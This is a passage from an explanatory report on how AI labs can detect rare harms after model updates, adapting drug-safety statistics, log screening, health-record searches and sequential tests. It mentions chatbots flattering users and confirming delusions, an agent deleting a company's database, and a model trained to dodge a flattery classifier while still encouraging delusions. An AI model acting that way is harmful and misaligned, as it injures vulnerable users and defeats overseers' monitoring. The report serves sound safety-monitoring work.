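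Bayesian methods deal with this by starting from the assumption that most products and complaints are unrelated, and moving away from it only as reports accumulate. One of them, the information component (IC), compares the observed number of reports with the number we'd expect if B attracted delusion reports at the average rate. Since 42 of all 6,400 reports concern delusions, we'd expect 400 × 42 ÷ 6,400 = 2.625 among B's 400. The observed count is 4.6 times that. (This is lower than the PRR because the average includes B's own reports.) In the version of the formula in *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine*, the analyst adds half a report to both numbers and takes the logarithm to base 2:

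IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5)]

The extra halves shrink the ratio towards 1, with a large effect when the counts are tiny that becomes very small as they grow. For delusions, the ratio falls from 4.6 to 12.5 ÷ 3.125 = 4.0, which gives an IC of 2.0. For deleted files, we'd expect 0.375 reports, so the ratio falls from 8.0 to 3.5 ÷ 0.875, which is also 4.0.

The two complaints now have the same IC, but we should be much less sure of the one about files. The lower end of the 95% interval is approximately

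IC − 3.3 ÷ (observed + 0.5)^0.5 − 2 ÷ (observed + 0.5)^1.5

The lower end is 1.02 for delusions, equivalent to a ratio of about 2.0, and −0.07 for deleted files, equivalent to 0.95. Analysts flag a pair when the lower end is above 0, so they would flag the delusions but not the deleted files.

The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM), which William DuMouchel introduced in 1999 for the FDA's reports, uses the whole database to set how much to shrink each ratio. If almost every pair has a ratio near 1, a ratio of 4.6 is more likely to be a fluke, so the method shrinks it further. DuMouchel fitted a mixture of two curves to all the ratios, but one curve is enough to show the idea. Suppose the lab's past reports justify adding 2 to both numbers instead of 0.5. The ratio for delusions becomes 14 ÷ 4.625, or 3.0, and the ratio for files becomes 5 ÷ 2.375, or 2.1. The geometric means are slightly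 lower than these ordinary averages, at 2.9 and 1.9.

*Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* (2026) flags a pair on this measure only if the lower limit of the EBGM is above 2. With the stronger shrinkage, the lower limit for delusions is about 1.8, so the 12 reports that easily met the other criteria would just miss this one.

Shrinkage reduces false alarms, but it can also delay a true one. Three reports of deleted databases might be the first sign that an update has made an agent reckless. For a harm that severe, it makes sense for someone to read every report, even if the ratio is low.

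### How the ratios go wrong

Even with thousands of reports, the PRR can mislead because it compares what people complain about, which publicity can change. It is fairly resistant to general publicity, but not to a story that links one harm to one version. If a newspaper story about version B doubles the number of people who report delusions on B, the count goes from 12 of 400 reports to 24 of 412, and the PRR rises from 6.0 to 11.7 with no additional harm. If the story is about chatbots in general and doubles delusion reports for every version, the PRR only falls to 5.9. If every kind of complaint about B rises by the same proportion, the PRR doesn't change.

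**Masking** happens when a common complaint hides a rarer one. Suppose users dislike B's new tone and send 2,000 complaints about it. The 12 delusion reports are now 0.5% of B's 2,400 reports, the same share as for other versions. The PRR falls from 6.0 to 1.0, although the number of delusion reports hasn't changed. This could easily happen after a model update. In April 2025, for example, many complaints about ChatGPT's flattery could have hidden a few reports about psychosis.

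Reports about other products can hide a problem too. If an older version had caused a scandal that added 150 delusion reports to the comparison group, delusions would account for 180 of that group's 6,150 reports, and B's PRR would again be about 1.0. This happened in Europe's database when so many people reported heavy menstrual bleeding after COVID-19 vaccination that the complaint stopped standing out for two unrelated drugs. An analyst can check for masking by removing the dominant product or complaint and recalculating the ratio.

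The way a lab groups versions can also hide a change. Suppose A and B share a name, and half of the reports about "other versions" are about A. If the lab counts A and B as one product, that product has 27 delusion reports out of 3,400, compared with 15 out of 3,000 for the rest. The PRR is then only 1.6, which is below the usual threshold, so the problem with B isn't flagged.

How finely the lab divides complaints also matters. *Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events* (Haguinet, Painter and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard medical dictionary files swelling of the eyelid far from swelling around the eye. If a lab had four separate codes for ways of reinforcing a delusion, it might see three reports under each and flag none of them. But very broad codes would mix the delusions with harmless complaints. Analysts of vaccine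 reports often get long lists of flagged symptoms that are hard to interpret, so *Adverse Event Enrichment Tests Using VAERS* (Li and Zhao, 2020) instead tests whether whole groups of related symptoms rank unusually high.

The PRR compares shares of reports, but it is most commonly misread as a rate of harm. Rothman, Lanes and Sacks (2004) liken it to the proportional mortality ratio, an old measure based on the share of deaths due to each cause. If a town eliminates heart disease, cancer will account for a larger share of its deaths even if no more people get cancer. Similarly, if B fixes so many ordinary annoyances that it receives 200 reports instead of 400, the same 12 delusion reports double the PRR to 12. If an update doubled every kind of harm, every PRR would stay at 1.

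### How well do the methods work for drugs?

Evans and colleagues tried their criteria on 15 drugs newly marketed in Britain that had attracted especially many reports. The criteria flagged 481 pairs of drug and reaction between 1996 and 1998. Of these, 70% were already known side effects, 13% were probably due to the disease being treated, and 17%, about 80 pairs, needed further evaluation. It is reassuring that the criteria found so many real effects, but the study looked only at flagged pairs, so it can't show how many real effects the criteria missed.

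Known side effects are also an easy test, because doctors look out for reactions already on the label and may be more likely to report them. Kefala, Painter and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset*, argue that a fair test should use only reports from before regulators confirmed the side effect. Otherwise, it measures how well a method confirms what is already known. To make such tests possible, they worked out when each known side effect was added to the official product information for drugs authorised across the EU. About a quarter were added after the drug went on sale.

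Haguinet and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 69 drugs that the FDA approved in 2015 and 2016. They took 2,337 pairs of drug and side effect that the FDA later added to labels, and checked whether the reports would have raised an alarm before the label changed. The standard IC did so for 50%. Their accuracy scores imply that it also flagged about 25% of the negative examples, though some of those may yet prove to be real side effects.

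They then tried borrowing evidence from similar complaints. Each pair of medical terms gets a similarity score between 0 and 1, and the estimate for one term uses evidence from the others in proportion to their similarity. If no other term is very similar, the estimate relies less on the others. The share of real side effects detected rose to 57%, and the alarms came about five months earlier on average. But the share of negative examples flagged also rose, to about 32%, so overall accuracy was no better. Borrowing might still be worthwhile for a lab that would rather investigate more false alarms than wait five months.

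The choice of threshold seems to matter more than the choice of ratio. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) cites studies in which different ratios performed about equally well once researchers had chosen suitable thresholds. If a threshold is too low, staff spend their time on false alarms, and if it's too high, they find real harms late or never. The agency advises organisations to test thresholds on their own database, because results from one database don't carry over reliably to another. It also reports that analysing subgroups separately, especially by age and by country or region, worked better than analysing everyone together, at least in large databases.

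One rule that the European Medicines Agency has tested requires three reports and a PRR whose confidence interval lies entirely above 1. It can pick up smaller increases than a rule that requires a PRR of at least 2. According to the agency's guidance, these ratios tend to be higher for drugs with higher relative risks in epidemiological studies. A high minimum ratio will therefore tend to miss harms that a drug makes only moderately more common.

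Most of the work of picking out a warning comes after the statistical screening. In 2025, the European Medicines Agency's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail, drawn from its database and other sources such as medical journals. Its safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals that year, 33 validated by the agency and 27 from national regulators. By the end of the year, 26 of the 60 had led to a recommendation to change the product information, and 21 were still under assessment. One signal, about elderly people who needed hospital treatment after a chikungunya vaccine, led to a formal review of the vaccine, and the agency says its reports database played a central role. A lab using these methods would also need people to read the cases behind each ratio, and should expect most of their investigations to end without a change to the model.

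### Which users are over-represented?

An update may harm one group of users much more than others. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this, which compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the users.

Suppose that people who use a chatbot for more than three hours a day are 2% of its users but send 10% of the reports about delusions. They are over-represented by a factor of 5. That could mean they suffer more harm, or it could mean they are readier to report it. To separate the two, Dai and colleagues use the number of reports per case of harm, which includes mistaken reports. The share of reports divided by the share of users is the same as the group's reports per user divided by the average for all users. Reports per user, in turn, are harms per user multiplied by reports per harm. Therefore

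over-representation = relative risk × (group's reports per harm ÷ average reports per harm),

where relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. If the group is over-represented by at least β, and its reports per harm are at most b times the average, then

relative risk ≥ β ÷ b.

If heavy users send at most twice as many reports per harm as average, their relative risk is at least 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5. In a more modest example from Dai and colleagues, β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, so the group suffers harm at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average.

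The test can run after every new report, with corrections for repeated checking and for the number of groups. Dai and colleagues tried it on US reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, which they divided into 29 groups by age and sex. With β set to 2 and a 10% chance of any false alarm, the version of the test they favour flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8. Raising β to 3 delayed the first alarm by about two weeks and the second by about one.

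This is impressive because the published analyses that found the same pattern came later and used more data. But Dai and colleagues already knew the answer, and they looked only at reports that mentioned myocarditis. They suggest that an analyst at the time would have known to do the same from early case studies. They also had to use separate figures for age and sex to estimate how many young men had been vaccinated.

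Dai and colleagues tried a harder case, mortgages, using 2019 data from three large US lenders. They defined the harm as being refused a loan despite having a healthy level of debt relative to income. The data included no real complaints, so they simulated them for 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. When applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to complain about a refusal, the test at β = 1.2 needed 638 reports on average to raise its first alarm, and the group it flagged had a true relative risk of 1.70 on average. At β = 1.8, it needed about 16,400 reports and found groups with a relative risk of 1.98. They therefore recommend starting with a low β and raising it as reports accumulate.

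In another simulation, applicants with the worst finances complained most, so many complaints did not involve the harm in question. The favoured test still found groups with relative risks of 1.65 to 1.76. A faster version, whose error guarantee is only approximate, did much worse at one setting, where the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.05. This can happen because b was as high as 2.7 for some group in this simulation. Under the formula, even β = 1.6 then guarantees a relative risk of only about 0.6, which does not guarantee elevated harm.

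The method's weak point is that b can't be calculated from reports alone. Dai and colleagues could calculate it only because they had the full mortgage data and had generated the complaints themselves. A lab would have to estimate it, perhaps by contacting a random sample of users in each group and checking how many harms had gone unreported. The lab also needs to know each group's share of users. It can easily group users by hours of use, but it seldom knows which users have a history of psychosis, and they may well be the group it most needs to examine.

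### Dividing reports by use

A lab knows how much each version is used, so it can avoid some of the problems with the PRR. Drug companies include sales and prescription figures in their periodic safety reports, but Haguinet and colleagues note that analysts less often use these figures directly in disproportionality analysis.

Suppose B has handled 40 million conversations and the other versions 600 million. The 12 delusion reports on B come to 0.3 per million conversations, and the 30 on other versions to 0.05 per million. The ratio is 6, the same as the PRR, because in this example B and the other versions attract the same number of reports overall, 10 per million conversations. In general,

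ratio of reports per conversation = PRR × (B's total reports per conversation ÷ other versions' total reports per conversation).

The PRR is misleading whenever that last factor is far from 1. The table reuses the earlier examples, with the same amount of use throughout.

| What changed | PRR | Ratio of reports per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2,000 complaints about B's tone | 1.0 | 6.0 |
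| B attracts half as many reports, but the same 12 about delusions | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| 150 more delusion reports about an older version | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A story doubles delusion reports about B | 11.7 | 12.0 |

Dividing reports by use solves the problem of unrelated complaints about B. It doesn't remove the effect of the older version's scandal, but the lab can do that by comparing B only with A. It also doesn't correct for the newspaper story, which inflates the number of reports but leaves the number of conversations accurate.

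It doesn't solve the problem of small counts either. In the running example, if people report 6% of severe harms, the lab will receive 0.06 reports per million conversations under A and 0.12 under B. With 1% of the traffic, B would produce about one report every eight days. Even if the lab knows A's rate precisely, it needs about 8 reports on B before the confidence interval around a ratio of 2 is entirely above 1. That would take about 67 days, during which B would injure about 67 more people than A would have. A strict minimum ratio of 2 would be a poor choice here, because B's true ratio is exactly 2 and chance would put the estimate below the minimum about half the time.

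Several biases remain even with perfect records of use. The people using B may differ from those using A, for instance if paying customers get updates first. People may also report more problems with B because it is new. If a delusion takes six weeks to develop and a relative takes another month to report it, B will look safe in its first weeks, and some reports that arrive in that time will be about harm that began under A. The lab should therefore sort cases by when the harm started, as far as that is known, and compare versions after similar periods of use.

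The unit of use also affects the answer. If B encourages people to have one long conversation instead of three short ones, harms per conversation could triple while harms per user stay the same. A lab can calculate the rate per user, per conversation and per hour, and investigate if they lead to different conclusions.

The harm itself may also reduce reporting, since people who believe a chatbot seldom complain about it. If B is more convincing than A, reports per conversation could fall while the number of delusions rises.

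## What can a lab find by searching its own conversation records?

A user who believes everything a chatbot tells them may never file a complaint, but the lab still has the conversation on its servers. Active surveillance can find it, though the search is difficult because almost all the recorded conversations are harmless.

### Screening in stages

Nobody can read 100 million conversations a day, so labs search in stages. First, a classifier that uses little compute sorts all the conversations, or a random sample of them, into categories. A stronger model that uses more compute then checks the conversations the classifier flags, and people review those that remain.

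In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) describe such a search at Anthropic. They searched 1,499,397 random consumer conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025 for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations that looked irrelevant, leaving 110,233 (about 7%). A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the risk in each of these on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". If Claude had confirmed a user's delusion, for example, that counted as a severe risk of distorting their beliefs.

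To find out what Haiku's screening missed, the researchers ran both models on 5,000 other conversations. Haiku discarded about 12% of those in which Opus found a moderate or severe problem. The researchers also compared Opus with a human labeller on 350 ratings from 50 conversations. Opus and the labeller gave the same rating 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. Being within one level is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, especially if the lab only wants to count severe cases.

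A model grouped the flagged conversations and summarised each group, so staff didn't have to read private chats. OpenAI uses human reviewers, and if they find an imminent threat to other people, it may refer the case to the police. It says it doesn't refer self-harm cases, for privacy reasons. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

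### Why most flags are false

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless conversations it does not flag. Suppose the lab in the running example runs a very good classifier, with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, on a full day's traffic.

| | Harm in 1 of 10,000 | Harm in 1 of a million (version A) | Harm in 2 of a million (version B) |
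|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 10,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Real cases flagged | 9,000 | 90 | 180 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 99,990 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of flags that are real | 8.3% | 0.09% | 0.18% |

For the one-in-a-million harm, more than 99.9% of the flags are false. If a reviewer needs two minutes per flagged conversation, the lab would need about 417 people working an eight-hour day to find 90 cases.

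The number of flags is also useless for measuring the harm. When version B doubles the harm, the daily total rises only from 100,090 to 100,180. A slight change in writing style between versions might easily change the number of false alarms by more than that. If specificity fell from 99.9% to 99.8%, the flags would nearly double with no additional injuries.

The lab could try to subtract the false alarms it expects, but it would need to know the search's specificity almost perfectly. If it believed the specificity was 99.91% when it was really 99.9%, it would estimate the rate of harm under A at about 112 in a million instead of 1.

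OpenAI acknowledges this problem and compares it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. To catch a useful share of the real cases, it has to accept some false positives.

A second, stronger model can filter out most of the false alarms. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real cases it receives and rejects 99% of the false ones. Under A, reviewers would get about 1,000 false alarms and 81 real cases a day, which a small team could read. Under B, they would get 162 real cases. But this assumes the two models make unrelated mistakes. Both may wrongly flag a novelist's suicide scene or miss a user who describes a plan in euphemisms.

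### Estimating a rate from a few thousand reviews

The lab can estimate how common a harm is without reviewing every flag. In two-stage sampling, which applies stratified sampling to live traffic, the classifier scores every conversation and people review a random sample from each range of scores, reading a larger share of the high-scoring ones. If they read 1 in 50 of the high-scoring conversations, each case they find there counts as 50 in the estimate.

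Here is an invented example for the harm that occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations:

| Classifier score | Conversations | Real cases | Share reviewed | Cases found on average | Each counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 109,000 | 9,000 | 1 in 50 | 180 | 50 |
| Middle | 1 million | 900 | 1 in 200 | 4.5 | 200 |
| Low | 98.9 million | 100 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.005 | 20,000 |

The weighted total averages 9,000 + 900 + 100 = 10,000, the true number of cases. The estimate is unbiased even though most of the high-scoring conversations are harmless, because the classifier's scores only affect how likely a conversation is to be reviewed, and the reviewers decide whether it counts as a case. This takes about 12,000 reviews, while a simple random sample would need about 390,000 to be equally precise.

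Reading thousands of low-scoring conversations is the lab's only protection against a harm the classifier doesn't recognise, even though reviewers would normally find a case there only about once in 200 days. If an update caused 10,000 additional cases a day among all low-scoring conversations, reviewers would find one about every two days, and the lab would soon know that something had changed.

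This sampling doesn't work for the one-in-a-million harm. The low-scoring sample would almost never contain a case, and reading 1 in 50 of the high-scoring conversations would turn up fewer than two cases a day. The lab would have to send all the high-scoring conversations to the stronger model and have people read every case it confirmed. The lab could then detect the doubling among cases that both models recognise, but not among cases that either model misses.

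Even that comparison requires the lab to use the same classifiers and reviewer instructions before and after the update. OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be directly comparable with past ones because its measurement tools evolve. Reviewers also shouldn't know which version produced a conversation, since they may look harder for problems in the new version.

### Distress, bad replies and injuries

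A lab can measure how many users are in distress, how often the model replies badly to them, and how many people the model injures. These quantities are easy to confuse, and most published figures are about the first two.

OpenAI's best-known figures, from October 2025, measure distress. It estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users are in more than one group. The shares of messages are lower, at 0.01% for psychosis or mania, 0.05% for suicidal thoughts (including implicit signs) and 0.03% for attachment. OpenAI says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. The figures could also rise simply because more people in distress started using ChatGPT.

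For bad replies, OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 on October 3, 2025 had reduced responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65% to 80%. It measured the improvement in three ways:

| Fall in undesired replies | Real conversations, compared with August's GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o | Automated test, compared with August's GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 39% | 89% |
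| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 42% | 94% |

The automated test probably exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models were getting wrong, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), so the old version was bound to score badly. The estimates from real conversations are more relevant, but OpenAI gives only the relative change. In 10,000 conversations with people in distress, a 65% fall could mean a drop from 1,000 bad replies to 350, or from 100 to 35.

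People also disagree about which replies are bad. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether responses in difficult conversations were desirable, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Agreement would presumably be much higher on ordinary conversations, but a lab can't expect a classifier to settle the cases that clinicians disagree about.

Independent researchers also tested three versions of ChatGPT on prompts that a person with psychosis might write. All three had high rates of inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies, though GPT-5 did better than the free product, according to JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*. The researchers considered the rates unacceptable for a clinical or public health setting, Psychiatric News reports. Such a test can show that bad replies are easy to produce, but it can't measure how often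 real users get them.

Anthropic's newer figures, from December 2025, come closer to measuring harm. Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. They calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, as in the running example, would have about 76,000 of these daily. They also found signs in 0.048% of conversations that the user had actually adopted a false belief. Some of these users had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or lost money.

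These rates are far higher than one in a million, mainly because most of the cases are much less serious than a suicide or a psychotic episode. The rates could also be too low or too high, and Sharma and colleagues say they aren't precise estimates. They think the second figure is probably too low, because some users act on a false belief without mentioning it. But a false-positive rate of only 0.03% would account for more than a third of the 0.076%, and a check of 50 conversations is too small to rule that out.

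### What the records leave out

If a user in crisis stops writing, the lab can't tell whether they recovered, got bored, switched to another chatbot, went to hospital or died. The people hurt most may therefore leave the shortest records. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. With the user's permission, a lab could ask the contact what happened, although OpenAI doesn't propose this.

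Many harms develop over several conversations, but Sharma and colleagues could examine only one conversation at a time. OpenAI also notes that signs of risk can be spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations. To connect these signs, a lab would have to keep records for longer and link everything one person has written, which would make the privacy problem worse. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for only a limited time. To study a whole year, Sharma and colleagues had to use conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which aren't typical.

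Whole categories of traffic may also be missing. Anthropic's search covered only consumer accounts, and OpenAI's deployment simulations had similar gaps.

A classifier also finds little that its designers weren't looking for. Anthropic's first stage discarded purely technical conversations, which was reasonable in a study of users' beliefs and decisions, but it would probably have discarded a session in which an agent deleted a company's database. A lab could search for destructive commands, which are much easier to recognise than a delusion, though it would be hard to tell which deletions the user wanted. Agents may also become harder to check in other ways, since the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports such a trend among frontier models.

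A lab can estimate how much its detectors miss by planting test cases. In 2026, outside testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tried this on ChatGPT's alerts to parents. They discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to a parent, and received no alerts. They received alerts only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked, so most of the tests may have ended too early, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story. The testers' organisation answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. An alert to a parent may need a higher threshold than a flag for research, so the test doesn't show how well OpenAI's other monitoring works.

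Some severe cases would be easy to find, but finding them is of little use unless someone acts on them. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages in Allan Brooks's conversations.

### Searching health records

Hospitals have the opposite problem. They know who became ill, but usually not what a chatbot said to them.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, 2026) searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They looked for AI-related words in notes from December 2022 to April 2026, kept the patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and read the remaining notes. They found 28 patients, or 0.013%, whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had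 used chatbots harmlessly, for example to look up recipes. Counting the notes that mention AI would not have separated these three groups.

Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened, 17 were in their first psychotic episode. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had triggered new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3. This suggests that a lab should watch for users who are already becoming ill, although the categories were difficult to apply and haven't been clinically validated.

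Bergson and colleagues' 0.013% is the share of mental health patients with a documented harm. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of all users and 0.01% of all messages show signs of an emergency, whatever its cause. There is no reason to expect these figures to be similar, so Bergson and colleagues' claim that they "converge" isn't convincing.

The records also provide little evidence about model versions. Doctors documented 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but that period makes up 23 of the study's 40 months, so about 16 cases would fall in it if cases were spread evenly over time. Chatbot use also grew during those years, and doctors probably became more likely to ask about it. Bergson and colleagues say that their study can't establish causation.

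A Danish team ran a similar search of more than ten million notes about nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, as PsyPost reports. They searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings. They found 38 patients for whom chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences, according to The Wall Street Journal's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors*. That is about 0.07% of the patients, five times the share at Vanderbilt, but the Danish team counted other mental harms as well as psychosis. Mentions of chatbots in the notes increased over time. Neuroscience News reports the team's warning that these cases are only a small part of the total.

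Record searches may miss many cases. One Vanderbilt psychologist reported seven patients in a single year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI (Becker's Behavioral Health, *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*). Bergson and colleagues found only four times as many in the whole centre's records over more than three years. This psychologist may attract such patients, but it's also likely that many colleagues never asked about chatbots or didn't write down the answer.

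To learn more, researchers need the conversations and medical records of the same people. Psychiatrists at UCSF and Stanford have begun studying patients' chat logs. The UCSF article *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* calls the link between psychosis and chatbots a "chicken and egg" problem, because heavy chatbot use may result from the illness rather than cause it.

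A lab could also ask users for permission to link their accounts to their health records. If 100,000 people who each have two conversations a day agreed, the lab could expect about 73 severe harms in their 73 million conversations a year under version A, and 146 under B. It could notice a doubling like this within a few months. But volunteers may be healthier or more cautious than other users, and their records would also include many crises unrelated to the chatbot.

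### Counting precursors

Because severe harms are so rare, a lab may want to count their precursors instead. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 article on chatbot safety, suggests several candidates. It describes users drifting towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, sometimes after a period of compulsive use, poor sleep and withdrawal from other people. This can happen without the chatbot writing anything obviously unsafe.

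Sharma and colleagues tested four possible precursors of harm: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it and personal vulnerability. Severe vulnerability appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. As each of the four became more severe, the share of conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions mostly rose, as did the share with signs that such distortion had happened.

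In the running example, suppose that emotional dependence appears in 1 in 1,000 conversations, and that 1 in 1,000 of those leads to the severe harm. At 1% of traffic, version B should produce about 1,000 conversations showing dependence each day. If B doubled that number, the lab would notice on the first day, long before it could detect the rise from one severe harm a day to two. The classifier would also be far more useful, since about half of its flags would be correct.

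Monitoring a precursor to detect changes in a harm works only if the update changes the rates of both together. The rate of harm is the rate of the precursor multiplied by the chance that the precursor leads to harm, and an update can change either one.

| Version | Dependent conversations per million | Share that lead to harm | Harms per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
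| B makes more users dependent | 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| B treats dependent users worse | 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 2 |
| B makes users more open about their dependence | 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 |

If update B treats dependent users worse, the harm doubles but the precursor count doesn't change. If B only makes users more open, the count rises and the lab might withdraw a good update because of a false alarm.

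Medicine has a well-known example of a misleading precursor. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, because patients with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but in a large trial, patients on two of the drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo.

A lab could make the same mistake by training a model until the precursor disappears. If it taught a chatbot to avoid the phrases its classifier treats as flattery, the count would fall even if the chatbot kept encouraging delusions in other words. Precursors are also unreliable when people try to avoid detection. If fewer requests for weapons instructions are flagged, fewer people may be asking, or they may have learned to disguise their requests. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe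 monitoring as useful but substantially limited, and say developers therefore combine it with other safeguards.

User ratings are an especially poor precursor. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice got a lower share than average, often because the users regretted what they had done. A lab that relied on thumbs-down ratings might therefore miss a rise in delusions, even if it noticed a rise in actions that users regretted, such as sending messages to ex-partners.

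The best precursors are probably those closest to the injury, such as the model endorsing a delusion that the user is about to act on. These are rarer than general signs of dependence, so the lab needs more conversations to count them, but the rate of harm is less likely to change without their rate changing too. Each time the lab confirms a severe case, it should check whether the precursor appeared beforehand. If the precursor is often missing, the lab needs a different one.

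Even a large rise in a good precursor can be hard to interpret. In more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, Sharma and colleagues found that signs of vulnerability and of possible distortion both became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before. But the increase continued gradually over several months, and users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The mix of people leaving ratings may also have changed, because as models improve, fewer users rate a conversation just to complain about a simple mistake. Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine how much of the increase, if any, was due to the new models.

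## How can a lab keep checking for harm without constant false alarms?

Whether a lab counts severe cases or their precursors, it will want to compare versions A and B every day so that it can act as soon as B looks worse. But an ordinary statistical test's 5% false-alarm rate applies only if the lab looks at the data once, at a time chosen in advance. Each extra look increases the overall chance of mistaking random variation for harm.

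### Why a daily 5% test fails

*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) shows how quickly the chance of a false alarm grows when researchers repeatedly test results as they accumulate and stop at the first one that is significant at the 5% level. The figures below assume that the two treatments are equally good.

| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
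| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

A lab that tested daily would therefore have about a 19% chance of a false alarm within ten days, and a 37% chance within 100. If it never stopped, it would eventually get one for certain. (The growth slows down because each day's total includes all the earlier data.)

Pocock's method makes each test stricter. For ten looks, each test should use a significance level of about 1.06% instead of 5%, and for 20 looks about 0.75%, which brings the overall false-alarm rate back to 5%. But researchers must choose the number of looks in advance, which suits a clinical trial whose committee meets twice a year better than a lab with a live dashboard.

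Software companies have already faced the problem of false alarms from repeated checks. Netflix tests new software on a small, randomly chosen share of its traffic, in what engineers call a canary test. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that Netflix developers kept repeating tests designed for a single use, hoping to catch faults early. The paper recommends a sequential test, which is designed for repeated checking.

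### The sequential probability ratio test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) in the 1940s. It tracks how much better one explanation fits the data than another. Suppose the lab wants to know whether B has doubled the harm. Let μ be the number of cases it would expect among B's conversations at A's rate, and c the number it has observed. The log-likelihood ratio is then

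c × ln 2 − μ.

Each observed case adds 0.69 to the score, and each expected case subtracts 1. The lab raises an alarm if the score reaches an upper limit, and concludes that the harm rate hasn't doubled if the score falls to a lower limit. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of catching a true doubling, Wald's approximate limits are ln(0.80 ÷ 0.05) = 2.77 and ln(0.20 ÷ 0.95) = −1.56. If B has 1% of the traffic in the running example, the lab expects one case a day at A's rate and two at double that rate. At the doubled rate, the score rises by about 0.39 a day and reaches the upper limit in about a week.

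The drawback is that the lab must choose the size of the increase beforehand. For an increase by a factor of RR, the score is c × ln(RR) − (RR − 1) × μ. Suppose there are 8 observed cases (c) against 2 expected (μ), a fourfold excess. A lab that had planned for a doubling would get a score of 3.5 and raise the alarm. A lab that had planned for a 20% rise would get only 1.1, and one that had planned for a tenfold rise would get 0.4, because 8 cases are far fewer than the 20 it was looking for. Neither of these labs would raise the alarm.

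Martin Kulldorff and five colleagues solved this problem for vaccines with the maximised SPRT, or MaxSPRT, which they published in 2011. At each look, the analyst uses whichever increase fits the data best. That is always c ÷ μ, the observed number divided by the expected number. Putting it into the formula gives

log-likelihood ratio = μ − c + c × ln(c ÷ μ)

when c is greater than μ, and the score is 0 otherwise. For 8 cases against 2 expected, it is 2 − 8 + 8 × ln 4 = 5.1.

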